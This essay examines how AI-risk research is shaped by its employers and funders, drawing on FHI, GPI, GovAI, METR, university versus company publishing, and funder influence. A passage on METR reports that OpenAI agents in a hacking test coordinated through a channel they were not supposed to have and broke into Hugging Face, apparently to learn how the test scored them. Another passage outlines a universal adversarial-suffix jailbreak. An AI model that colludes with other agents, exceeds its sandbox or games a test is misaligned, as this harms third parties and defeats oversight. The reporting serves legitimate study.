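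Ough reports that the faculty complained about FHI staff using Gmail instead of the university's system and travelling without completing risk assessments. In one case FHI forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. By then, according to Ough, FHI was larger than the faculty and got more money and attention, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers. The faculty was therefore responsible for the contracts, travel and accounts of dozens of people whose work it had little reason to value. Each complaint is trivial, but a small office that kept having to deal with them might well have lost patience.

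Some of FHI's people agree that it was at fault. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg admits, "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality." He also says FHI made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them, and that it kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Bostrom puts more of the blame on the faculty, and wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

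Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. Even the case against the institute relies largely on their accounts, because Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to be interviewed. Several former staff said relations got worse after he arrived. But FHI also received its largest grant and began to grow quickly in 2018, so the faculty might have objected under any chair. *Asterisk*, which published Ough's article, discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor.

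The most convincing explanation is that FHI grew too large for the faculty to administer, and that Bostrom did too little to keep the faculty on his side. This fits the reason he says the university gave him, and it fits the timing, since the trouble became serious when FHI was at its largest and best funded. But it doesn't show that closure was necessary, because Oxford could have moved the institute elsewhere in the university or let it become independent, as FHI's AI governance team already had.

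### Why did GovAI leave Oxford?

That team became GovAI, which left the university in 2021. GovAI explained at the time that its director, Allan Dafoe, had an opportunity to take a senior job at the AI company DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as a university research centre depended on his appointment, so it chose to become an independent non-profit.

Sandberg gives a different reason in his history of FHI. He says GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the faculty's administrators had imposed.

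The two accounts can be reconciled. GovAI also said that it had already been considering a non-profit, partly because an independent organisation would have much less administration. Most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks anyway. The administrative burden made leaving attractive, and the decision about Dafoe probably determined when GovAI left.

GovAI and Sandberg also wrote in different circumstances. In 2021, GovAI still needed Oxford's goodwill because several FHI staff who planned to work with the new organisation needed the university's permission. Sandberg wrote just before FHI closed and had less reason to be tactful.

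After leaving FHI, GovAI stayed in the same building, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at FHI. Dafoe became GovAI's president while leading a team at DeepMind, which raised questions about conflicts of interest. When it relaunched, GovAI thanked three funders: Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and the Centre for Emerging Risk Research. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building, was its temporary fiscal sponsor.

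The new organisation started with a core team of ten, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, and was already advertising for a chief of staff to take over many of the director's duties. By the end of 2025 it had about as many staff as FHI at its peak and was still growing, whereas FHI had the money to keep hiring but couldn't get permission.

This is good evidence that leaving helped GovAI grow, but demand for AI policy research also rose greatly after 2022. Oxford had also helped GovAI at the start. GovAI called the university and FHI "an excellent initial home", and a group of unknown researchers would have found it harder to attract donors and collaborators without the university's name. FHI itself could hardly have started anywhere else, since Martin gave his money to Oxford.

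### GPI's unexplained closure

GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI but was a more conventional academic institute, publishing mostly in established journals of philosophy and economics. Ough calls it less zany than FHI and "more academically legible", and cites it as a comparable organisation that survived the faculty's bureaucracy. But GPI closed the year after FHI.

On its website, the Global Priorities Institute lists its achievements, including 20 academic workshops, and says that other researchers will continue much of the work, but it gives no reason for closing. The university does not seem to have published an explanation either. There are three obvious possibilities, with little evidence for any of them.

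GPI may have run short of money, though it had a generous donor until at least 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's operating costs some time after August 2022, and two more grants, worth £2,395,000 in total, after February 2023. These grants don't show whether GPI could cover its costs in 2026. Some of the money went through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation, which may have spared GPI some of the delays that FHI experienced.

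Changes of leadership may also have made it harder for GPI to continue. The economist Eva Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed the founding director, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* describes Vivalt's plans to add more empirical economics, expand into psychology and possibly AI, and build a network of economists at other universities. She later resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales, a GPI philosopher, became acting director. An institute without a permanent director is easier to close, and it may have trouble persuading donors to commit money for several years.

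The third possibility is that the faculty, which had closed FHI only 15 months earlier, no longer wanted to run an institute of this kind. But GPI's staff have not publicly described a hiring freeze or a long dispute like FHI's, and they might have decided themselves that the institute had done its job. Under Vivalt's plan for a wider network, more of the research would take place elsewhere anyway.

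GPI's closure suggests that good journal publications won't protect an institute. They help its researchers find their next jobs, but they don't fund salaries or guarantee a university's support.

### Where the staff went

Most of FHI's best-known researchers found other ways to continue their work, but few of them did so at Oxford.

- Nick Bostrom now describes himself as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.
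- Anders Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm.
- Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School.
- Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to develop safe AI.
- Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, continues to study AI strategy.

Many others had left much earlier. Jan Leike, who worked on technical safety at FHI, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Katja Grace, with FHI's Owain Evans and others, began the project that became AI Impacts. Former staff also went to think tanks and government. Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of many junior researchers, but says they "have gone on to great things".

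This record is encouraging for someone considering a university institute, but it covers only the people Sandberg and Ough chose to mention, and a history of FHI is less likely to include former staff who left the field. FHI's most famous researchers also had books, prizes or influential friends, while a two-year postdoc whose contract ended during the freeze had far less to rely on.

GPI's directors had permanent posts to return to, Greaves at Oxford and Vivalt at Toronto. Some of its philosophers moved to other universities, including Elliott Thornley, who wrote *The Shutdown Problem* and took a postdoc at MIT. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, works at Forethought, an independent institute in Oxford. GPI's programme for young economists had the clearest results, with 14 university placements. Short contracts suited these economists because they had not yet started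 their doctorates.

Some of GPI's activities have also survived, including a lecture series it used to host in memory of the philosopher Derek Parfit. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) lists the 2025 lecture, by Jacob Nebel of Princeton, among its highlights. The institute studies practical ethics and grew out of the Uehiro Centre, which shared an office building with FHI until 2021.

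### Why have other university centres survived?

A university centre's income usually passes through the university's accounts, so outsiders seldom see a separate budget. The table therefore gives one large grant for each centre. The staff numbers come from McAleese's 2025 count, which covers only AI safety.

| Centre | Place in the university | AI safety staff, 2025 (FTE) | A large known grant |
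|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | Institute for Technology and Humanity | 3 | $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, including a director's post for five years from 2023 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Institute for Technology and Humanity | 25, of whom perhaps a quarter study the risks of advanced AI | £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, from 2016 |
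| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | Led by a professor of computer science | 10, or about 18 according to one of its researchers | About $11.4 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, from 2021 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | School of Foreign Service | 20 | $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, from 2019 |

These centres don't offer researchers much more job security than FHI did, since CSER still hires them on fixed-term contracts. CHAI remains open, but its latest progress report is old, which suggests that it may not be thriving.

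The centres differ most clearly in how well they fit the part of the university that runs them. CSER spent its early years in a Cambridge centre for interdisciplinary research and now belongs to an institute that studies technology from several disciplines. Its colleagues expect to work with lawyers, biologists and computer scientists. CHAI's director, Stuart Russell, is a computer scientist in one of the world's largest computer science departments, where a group of 20 is not unusual. CSET's policy analysts work in a school that trains diplomats. By contrast, most of FHI's staff worked outside the discipline of the faculty that employed them.

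Evidence from Oxford partly supports this explanation. The Uehiro Centre belonged to the same faculty as FHI, but practical ethics is a recognised branch of philosophy, and the centre became a larger institute. The Oxford Martin School was set up for interdisciplinary research, and in 2026 its AI Governance Initiative was recruiting a postdoc to study AI risk. The initiative's co-director, Robert Trager, was on GovAI's core team when GovAI relaunched as a non-profit. Oxford therefore still employs people to work on these questions, mostly outside the faculty that closed FHI.

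GPI fits the pattern less well because it closed even though many of its staff were philosophers (it also employed economists and psychologists). GPI and FHI belonged to the same faculty, so their closures are also better evidence about that faculty than about universities in general.

A founder with a permanent post may help an institute survive, since the university can't wait for the founder's contract to end. Huw Price held a senior chair in philosophy at Cambridge when he co-founded CSER, and Russell had been a professor at Berkeley for decades before CHAI opened. But a permanent post isn't always enough, since Greaves was an Oxford professor too. The founder's post protects the institute only while the founder is willing to run it.

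Good relations with the rest of the university probably matter as well. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became CSER's first executive director while still working for FHI, believes that FHI could have avoided much of its trouble. His later career at Cambridge is some evidence for that view, though it may also make him more sympathetic to universities than Bostrom is.

Funding may soon become a more serious problem for some of the surviving institutes. The grants to the Leverhulme Centre and CHAI listed in the table were both due to run out in about 2026. If the centres cannot replace this money, some of their researchers will lose their jobs, even if the universities are willing to keep the centres open.

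## How does the employer change what gets researched and published?

In its early years FHI spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory, partly because it had a European grant for the subject. Sandberg recalls that its researchers also felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. He quotes an online comment by a member of the institute, who explained that without enough private donors they had to "chase academic funding pots" and therefore do some less relevant work. The member feared that donors would then hold this work against them.

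FHI's researchers kept writing despite the pressure. The institute counted 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters from November 2005 to July 2007, with 32 more papers in preparation. That is about ten journal papers for each of its four researchers, including Bostrom, though associates and co-authors elsewhere must have written some of them. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's purpose.

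FHI moved away from human enhancement around 2010, when the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and AI looked more important. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). By 2019 FHI had plenty of unrestricted money, and Eric Drexler could publish *Reframing Superintelligence* as an FHI technical report. The report argues at length that advanced AI need not be a single agent with goals. Oxford was the employer throughout, so the change in funding probably explains more of this shift in research and publishing than the university does. The subject had also become more respectable, partly because of FHI's work.

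### Journal papers, datasets and forum posts

The website of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lists 40 papers on ethics and future generations, written by its own staff and outsiders who contributed to its working-paper series. Of these, 19 are published or forthcoming in journals, seven are chapters in edited books, and 14 are available only as working papers or technical reports. The journals include *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which few people in AI policy read. GPI's philosophy list on the risks from AI has 13 papers. Six of them are in journals, all from 2023 or later.

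Several of GPI's papers attack ideas on which the field depends. David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023, is a good example. Many people in the field believe both that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. Thorstad showed that in a simple model the first belief undermines the second. Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

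v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If existential risk is 20 per cent every century, the future is worth four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, raises that to 4.1 centuries. The gain of a tenth of a century's value would be the same whatever the starting risk. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only one century. These results assume that later risk stays constant. If this period is unusually dangerous and humanity will be much safer afterwards, reducing the risk now is worth far more.

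GPI's philosophers also disagreed with some of FHI's work. In 2010 Sandberg, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that history makes some catastrophes look rarer than they are, because nobody survives the worst ones to record them. They called this the "anthropic shadow". Teruji Thomas of GPI replied in a 2024 working paper that this effect doesn't bias risk estimates in the way they had claimed.

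Philosophy journals favor papers that find a flaw in a popular argument, and can publish them even if readers have no idea what to do about the flaw. An institute that advises governments has less use for such a paper, though it may need the criticism just as much.

Independent institutes publish fewer journal papers than universities do, and more work in other formats. Epoch AI maintains public datasets, METR reports on its tests of AI models, and MIRI's researchers have written a lot for online forums. GovAI's researchers have published in *Science* and in *International Organization*, a leading politics journal, but they also write opinion pieces for *The Washington Post* and the legal site *Lawfare*. A university hiring committee would ignore most of these opinion pieces, but they might be the only GovAI work that a minister's adviser reads.

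Online forums used to carry much of the theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kirchner and colleagues (*Researching Alignment Research*, 2022) compared 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum with 707 papers on arXiv, where scientists post work before peer review, and found theory mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. Their study predates ChatGPT, and the division is probably less sharp now that more forum writers also post papers.

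### Who writes AI safety papers?

Universities write most AI safety articles if the definition is broad. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown's CSET, uses a very broad one. According to ETO's *AI safety*, American organisations contributed to 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772, and their output grew by 365 per cent over the period. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the biggest producers.

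ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that even on this definition, safety is only about 2 per cent of AI research. But other researchers use the work. The average safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

By contrast, a much narrower count on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, found a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder for about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers with retrievable full text. The other three-quarters presumably come mostly from academics and company researchers outside the existential-risk field, the same people Stephen McAleese's headcount tends to miss.

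When each paper is credited only to its main organisation, MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, has the most papers, with 48. Mila, the Montreal institute where David Krueger works, has 46 and Google DeepMind has 42. When each paper is credited to every author's organisation, the companies lead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Company researchers evidently supervise and co-write a lot of work that people elsewhere lead. The topic of a trainee's paper may therefore come from a company employee, even though the trainee's university or programme gets the credit.

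### How companies' research differs from universities'

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. They divided credit for joint papers by author, so if two of a paper's four authors worked for OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

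The table gives their adjusted figures for all generative AI papers.

| Employer | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Carnegie Mellon, the largest university producer | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

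Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. In safety research alone, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Even after Strauss and colleagues adjusted for subject, a company paper had up to a 9 per cent chance of being among the most-cited 1 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for a university paper.

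However, the totals depend on a handful of famous papers. The dataset records no citations for OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters. Companies also gain citations by describing models that others use and test, so citation counts are a poor measure of how much a paper reduces risk.

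The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while the universities gave far more attention to bias and ethics. The universities published a little over twice as many papers overall, but they published 53 on misinformation to the companies' eight, and 53 on medical uses to the companies' nine. The companies did more than their share on hallucinations and coding errors, which customers complain about, with 24 papers to the universities' 28. Neither group did much on the high-risk subjects as a whole, which made up 6 per cent of the universities' papers and 4 per cent of the companies'.

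Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, which they think spread from the companies into universities through centres such as Berkeley's CHAI. They would like more work on harm to today's users. Someone who worries mainly about extinction wants companies to study alignment and testing, and so could read the same figures as good news.

Research that companies keep to themselves is still a concern. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. A company can stop publishing on a subject without telling anyone, whereas a university can hardly stop a tenured professor from publishing on it. The data end in March 2025, so they miss later output, and they exclude independent institutes.

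In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed only scholarly literature, most of it peer-reviewed. They searched two academic databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers, for a total of 383. They sorted the papers into eight risk groups. The largest dealt with errors caused by noisy or unusual data, and the smallest, undesirable behaviour, included the papers on superintelligence and existential risk.

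*AI Safety for Everyone*, a review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, concludes that AI safety is much wider than existential risk and grows naturally out of ordinary engineering. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are fixing today's systems and may put practical lawmakers off. The review's search terms included "robust", the usual word for a model that copes with noisy data, so the search was bound to find many papers on that subject. It also left out forum posts and most preprints, where researchers on existential risk often publish first. The review shows that journals and conferences mostly publish other kinds of safety work, but not how much work on existential risk goes on in universities.

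### What peer review adds, and how long it takes

In peer review, a journal or conference asks specialists, usually anonymous, whether a paper is good enough to publish and how to improve it. The authors don't choose these reviewers, which is the main difference from the checks an institute arranges for its own reports. The times in the table are rough.

| Output | Who checks it first | Usual wait after the authors finish |
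|---|---|---|
| Philosophy or economics article | An editor and two or three referees | 1 to 3 years, including earlier rejections |
| Machine-learning conference paper | Three or four reviewers | 4 to 5 months for a decision |
| Institute report | Colleagues and outside experts whom the authors choose | A few weeks to a few months |
| Forum post | Often nobody; readers comment afterwards | None |

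In 2013, Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon measured the delay between submission and publication for 2,700 papers in 135 journals. The average was nine months in chemistry and 18 in business and economics. These figures exclude any time a paper had already spent at journals that rejected it. Leading philosophy journals reject more than nine papers in ten, so that time is often the longest part of the delay. An author who waits four months for each of two rejections and then spends a year at a third journal waits 20 months in total.

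Machine-learning conferences are faster because they have fixed dates. NeurIPS, one of the largest, normally takes submissions in May, decides in September and meets in December. But its decisions depend partly on luck. In 2021 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23 per cent of them. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

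Authors can reduce the harm from publication delays by posting a draft first, as GPI did with its working papers. Leopold Aschenbrenner began *Existential Risk and Growth* as an intern at FHI, and it was a GPI working paper in 2020. It is still a working paper in GPI's final list, now with Philip Trammell as co-author, but plenty of people have already read it. Aschenbrenner later reached far more readers with *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about AI that he published on his own website.

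A draft is less useful than a published paper to people who need publications for their next job, and it may also fail to persuade sceptics. FHI's members began submitting papers to AI conferences because people who built AI systems doubted that AI safety involved any real science. Sandberg thinks this helped make the subject credible. A forum post with the same results would have reached mainly people who already agreed.

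Slow publication does most harm when the object of study changes quickly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their literature search in November 2023 and posted their review in February 2025, so it was 15 months out of date when it appeared. Referees may have caused little of that delay, since two people had to read and label 383 papers. A ten-year delay would not have affected the soundness of Thorstad's argument about constant risk.

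### METR's five weeks

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, and METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them, not to steal the answers.

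No journal could have reviewed and published METR's findings in time to affect what OpenAI did next. But METR could do the research only because OpenAI let it study what the agents had written and how they had reasoned. Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own computers, and the public could see even less. This kind of research therefore needs a company's consent, and other researchers can't easily check the findings. A university group might have obtained the same access, but its contracts office would have had to agree to the terms within days.

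University researchers have exposed failures in company models without asking permission. In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon, with Zifan Wang of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They tested whether someone could make a chatbot answer requests its developer had trained it to refuse, such as one for bomb-making instructions. They started with free models they could run on their own machines. A program added a string of characters to the request and kept changing the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". The finished strings often looked like gibberish.

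The same strings then worked on commercial models whose internal workings the researchers couldn't see, often on ChatGPT but seldom on Anthropic's Claude 2. The team told the companies before publishing. Like METR, they released their findings without waiting for peer review, but anyone with a suitable computer could repeat the experiment, and many did. Other researchers used it to develop further attacks and defences.

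Carnegie Mellon's method is better for weaknesses in a product anyone can use. It would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were working inside a private test and their conversations were on OpenAI's machines. Access like METR's will matter more as companies use more of their best models internally before releasing them.

### From a report to a rule

METR has also had more influence on company policy than most institutes. In September 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, its staff set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company states in advance which dangerous abilities would make its current precautions inadequate, tests its models for them, and stops if it finds them before it has better protection. Anthropic published the first such policy that month and credited METR's team with helping to develop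 the idea.

OpenAI followed with a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to do the same. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

California's law requires companies to write a safety policy but doesn't tell them what level of danger should make them stop. Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, and the most demanding part was its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

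The best comparison for a university is FHI's work on the misuse of AI. A 2017 workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), whose lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at FHI. The report recommended that researchers think about misuse before publishing and consider sharing some work only with selected people. A year later, OpenAI built GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, and at first withheld the full version because people might use it for spam or fake news. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November 2019.

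By then Brundage was working for OpenAI. Two of his co-authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked there when they helped write the report, so the company might have been cautious even without FHI. OpenAI also soon had another reason to keep its models private, because it could charge for access.

Amodei later founded Anthropic with Clark and others, and was running it when it adopted METR's idea. Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. So in both cases the idea reached the company through people who already knew each other, which probably mattered more than the type of employer.

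Sandberg lists other ways FHI influenced governments. Parliament invited at least eight FHI staff to give evidence or advice. Toby Ord advised the office of the UN secretary-general, and Britain's prime minister quoted his book, *The Precipice*, in a speech to the General Assembly. A minister praised *Future Proof* (2021), a report FHI helped write on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. Politicians were clearly listening, but none of this proves that FHI changed a decision. An independent institute's count of its meetings with ministers is limited as evidence in much the same way.

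### The employer or the person?

Universities and independent institutes attract and choose different people. Someone who enjoys refining one argument for two years is more likely to apply for a philosophy postdoc and more likely to be chosen for it. The two groups could therefore publish different work even if the employers had no effect. Comparing the same people under different conditions is more informative.

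GovAI is a useful case because much of the same team worked first at Oxford and then independently. Independence seems to have changed the size of the team much more than the kind of work it did. At Oxford, the team was already writing policy reports, such as Jeffrey Ding's 2018 study of China's AI capabilities, and its proposal for sharing windfall profits from AI appeared at a conference in 2020. GovAI's 2018 research agenda and the work on cooperation between AI systems that led to a $15 million foundation also date from before it left the university, and GovAI still includes both among its main achievements.

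Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers suggest that the publication format can vary even when the work stays almost the same. She and several FHI colleagues published the first survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018, after posting a draft the year before. AI Impacts, her independent group, published the 2022 results on its website, and she and her co-authors posted the next survey as a preprint in 2024. The surveys asked many of the same questions. Grace wanted the answers whoever employed her, but publishing in an academic journal was more useful to some of her co-authors than to her.

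Employers do change people's behaviour in other ways. Tripodi and colleagues found that academics try more novel work once they have tenure, and FHI's staff moved on from enhancement when they could afford to. Both groups changed topics without changing employer.

These cases suggest that researchers mostly bring their interests with them, and that job security and funding terms determine how freely they can pursue them. The employer has a stronger effect on the form of the work, its speed and who sees it first. However, there are only a few cases, and most involve unusually successful people. A better test would compare what applicants with the same interests published five years after narrowly winning or missing a university post. Nobody seems to have done this for existential-risk research, where there may be too few applicants to give a clear answer.

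## Do a few funders decide what the field studies?

Many independent institutes get most of their money from one or two sources, and Dustin Moskovitz now helps to fund both Coefficient Giving and SFF. Some influence is inevitable, since a foundation that pays only for AI safety will get papers about AI safety. Critics have a more serious worry, that researchers who depend on so few funders will avoid questions or conclusions those funders dislike.

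This could happen in at least four ways.

| Route | How it would work | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of grantees | Funders back people who already agree with them | Critics get fewer grants than supporters whose work is equally good |
| Self-censorship | Researchers drop findings they expect a funder to dislike | Abandoned drafts, or franker answers in anonymous interviews than in print |
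| Shared social circles | Disagreement can cost someone friends as well as grants | Insiders judge the same argument differently from outsiders |
| Shared training programmes | Institutes recruit from a few fellowships that the same donors pay for | Fellows' views converge during the programme |

Only the choice of grantees needs a decision by the funder. Researchers can censor themselves over a threat that nobody has made.

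### *Democratising Risk* and its reception

The best-known complaint came from two researchers at university institutes, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER. *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticised a "techno-utopian approach" that they thought dominated the field. This approach combines transhumanism (an interest in lives beyond the limits of human biology), total utilitarianism (the aim of creating as much well-being as possible, whoever has it) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future come first in some situations).

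Cremer and Kemp argued that few people hold these beliefs, yet the field's definitions assume them. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of ideal futures, to recruit from more disciplines and to give the public a say in policy.

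Cremer and Kemp said less about money. A footnote listed large gifts from Elon Musk, the billionaire Vitalik Buterin and Open Philanthropy, and they observed that the approach seemed to appeal to Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. Bostrom published his first definition in 2002, before FHI existed, so these donors can't have produced the idea, but they may have helped it outlast the alternatives. Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations for two of Bostrom's papers and 24 for one of the few alternatives.

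Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics, and the published version was the 28th. She wrote that the two of them had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that criticising leading figures would make it impossible to get funding from organisations such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the pair privately but didn't want to be named. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." This is direct testimony about self-censorship, but it comes from one side and the scholars are anonymous.

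Several funders replied under the post. William MacAskill said he was sorry that people had discouraged the authors, and invited anyone who wanted to write in-depth criticism of effective altruism or longtermism to ask him for funding. One grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against the authors or their institutes. Another wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also offered to pay for critiques. These promises suggest that the fear was greater than the funders' intentions warranted, but they can't remove it, because a critic who fails to get a grant two years later can't tell whether the criticism counted.

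Other readers thought the paper was weak. One complained that it covered too much and often asserted its case instead of arguing it. The same reader said it neglected the arguments for differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) and didn't explain how a democracy would represent future generations. Cremer and Kemp answered that nobody held orthodox papers to such a high standard, and that theirs was meant to list open questions, like a research agenda.

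Funders should turn down bad work, but they are more likely to judge work bad if they disagree with it. One commenter argued that more funders would help, provided they didn't defer to each other. If each funder has a 50 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good critic, the chance that five funders judging independently all reject the critic is about 3 per cent. If four of them copy the first, the chance is still 50 per cent.

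Cremer went further and called for breaking up the big funding bodies and giving ordinary members of the movement some control over grants. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) interviewed both authors, and its notes link to a reply titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money", which is the main objection. Donors can still choose to share control. In 2026, SFF had 12 part-time evaluators recommend grants, though Tallinn and Moskovitz still provided the money.

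Kemp was still affiliated with CSER in 2025, when he published a book on the collapse of societies. The paper evidently didn't end his career in the field, but his case isn't evidence about people who kept quiet.

### How Ahmed and her colleagues studied the field

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, examined the field from outside with four colleagues at Princeton: Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Their paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the online journal *First Monday* in 2024, asks how people in AI safety form and maintain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

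In an interview on Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed said that they began with the Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body. They then analysed four activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that these reinforce one another. A student might find the community through a forum, follow its career advice into an AI company, and read its research there. Because members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach people who have never heard of the forums.

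Ahmed later called the result an "epistemic monoculture" in the title of a talk, according to the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). In a monoculture, everyone relies on the same assumptions and so can make the same mistake. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up her group's observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials and disclose attempts to find faults in their work, so that outsiders could check it.

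Ahmed's group gives good evidence that the networks exist, but weaker evidence that funders control what people conclude. They didn't compare AI safety with another young field, and anyone who starts from one donor's grantees is likely to find a well-connected community. The collapse of the Future Fund in November 2022 partly tested whether funders have this control. The group found the community "still going strong" afterwards, so the community's ideas didn't depend on that one donor, but Open Philanthropy had similar priorities and was still making grants.

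There is also evidence of disagreement within the field. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* reports on interviews with 17 specialists. Many held the standard view that the main danger is an AI takeover, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, and participants were supposed to give their own views without deferring to others, according to *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Seventeen people are too few to measure how common dissent is. The Global Priorities Institute is a stronger counterexample, because its philosophers argued against several of the field's central ideas while Open Philanthropy was helping to fund it.

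### Grants and hiring

The clearest evidence of funders' influence is their choice of grantees. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several groups and topics, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be conscious, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with better reasoning. Researchers studying AI consciousness lost the field's largest funder, although nobody had refuted their work. Coefficient has been open about these gaps and has asked other donors to fill them. Some have, including the Swiss foundation Macroscopic, which lists AI welfare among its priorities.

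A funder can also react to what someone says in public. Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements, which SFF's announcement called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". That wording doesn't show that SFF objected to a research finding, but the withdrawal may still make other grantees more careful about what they post.

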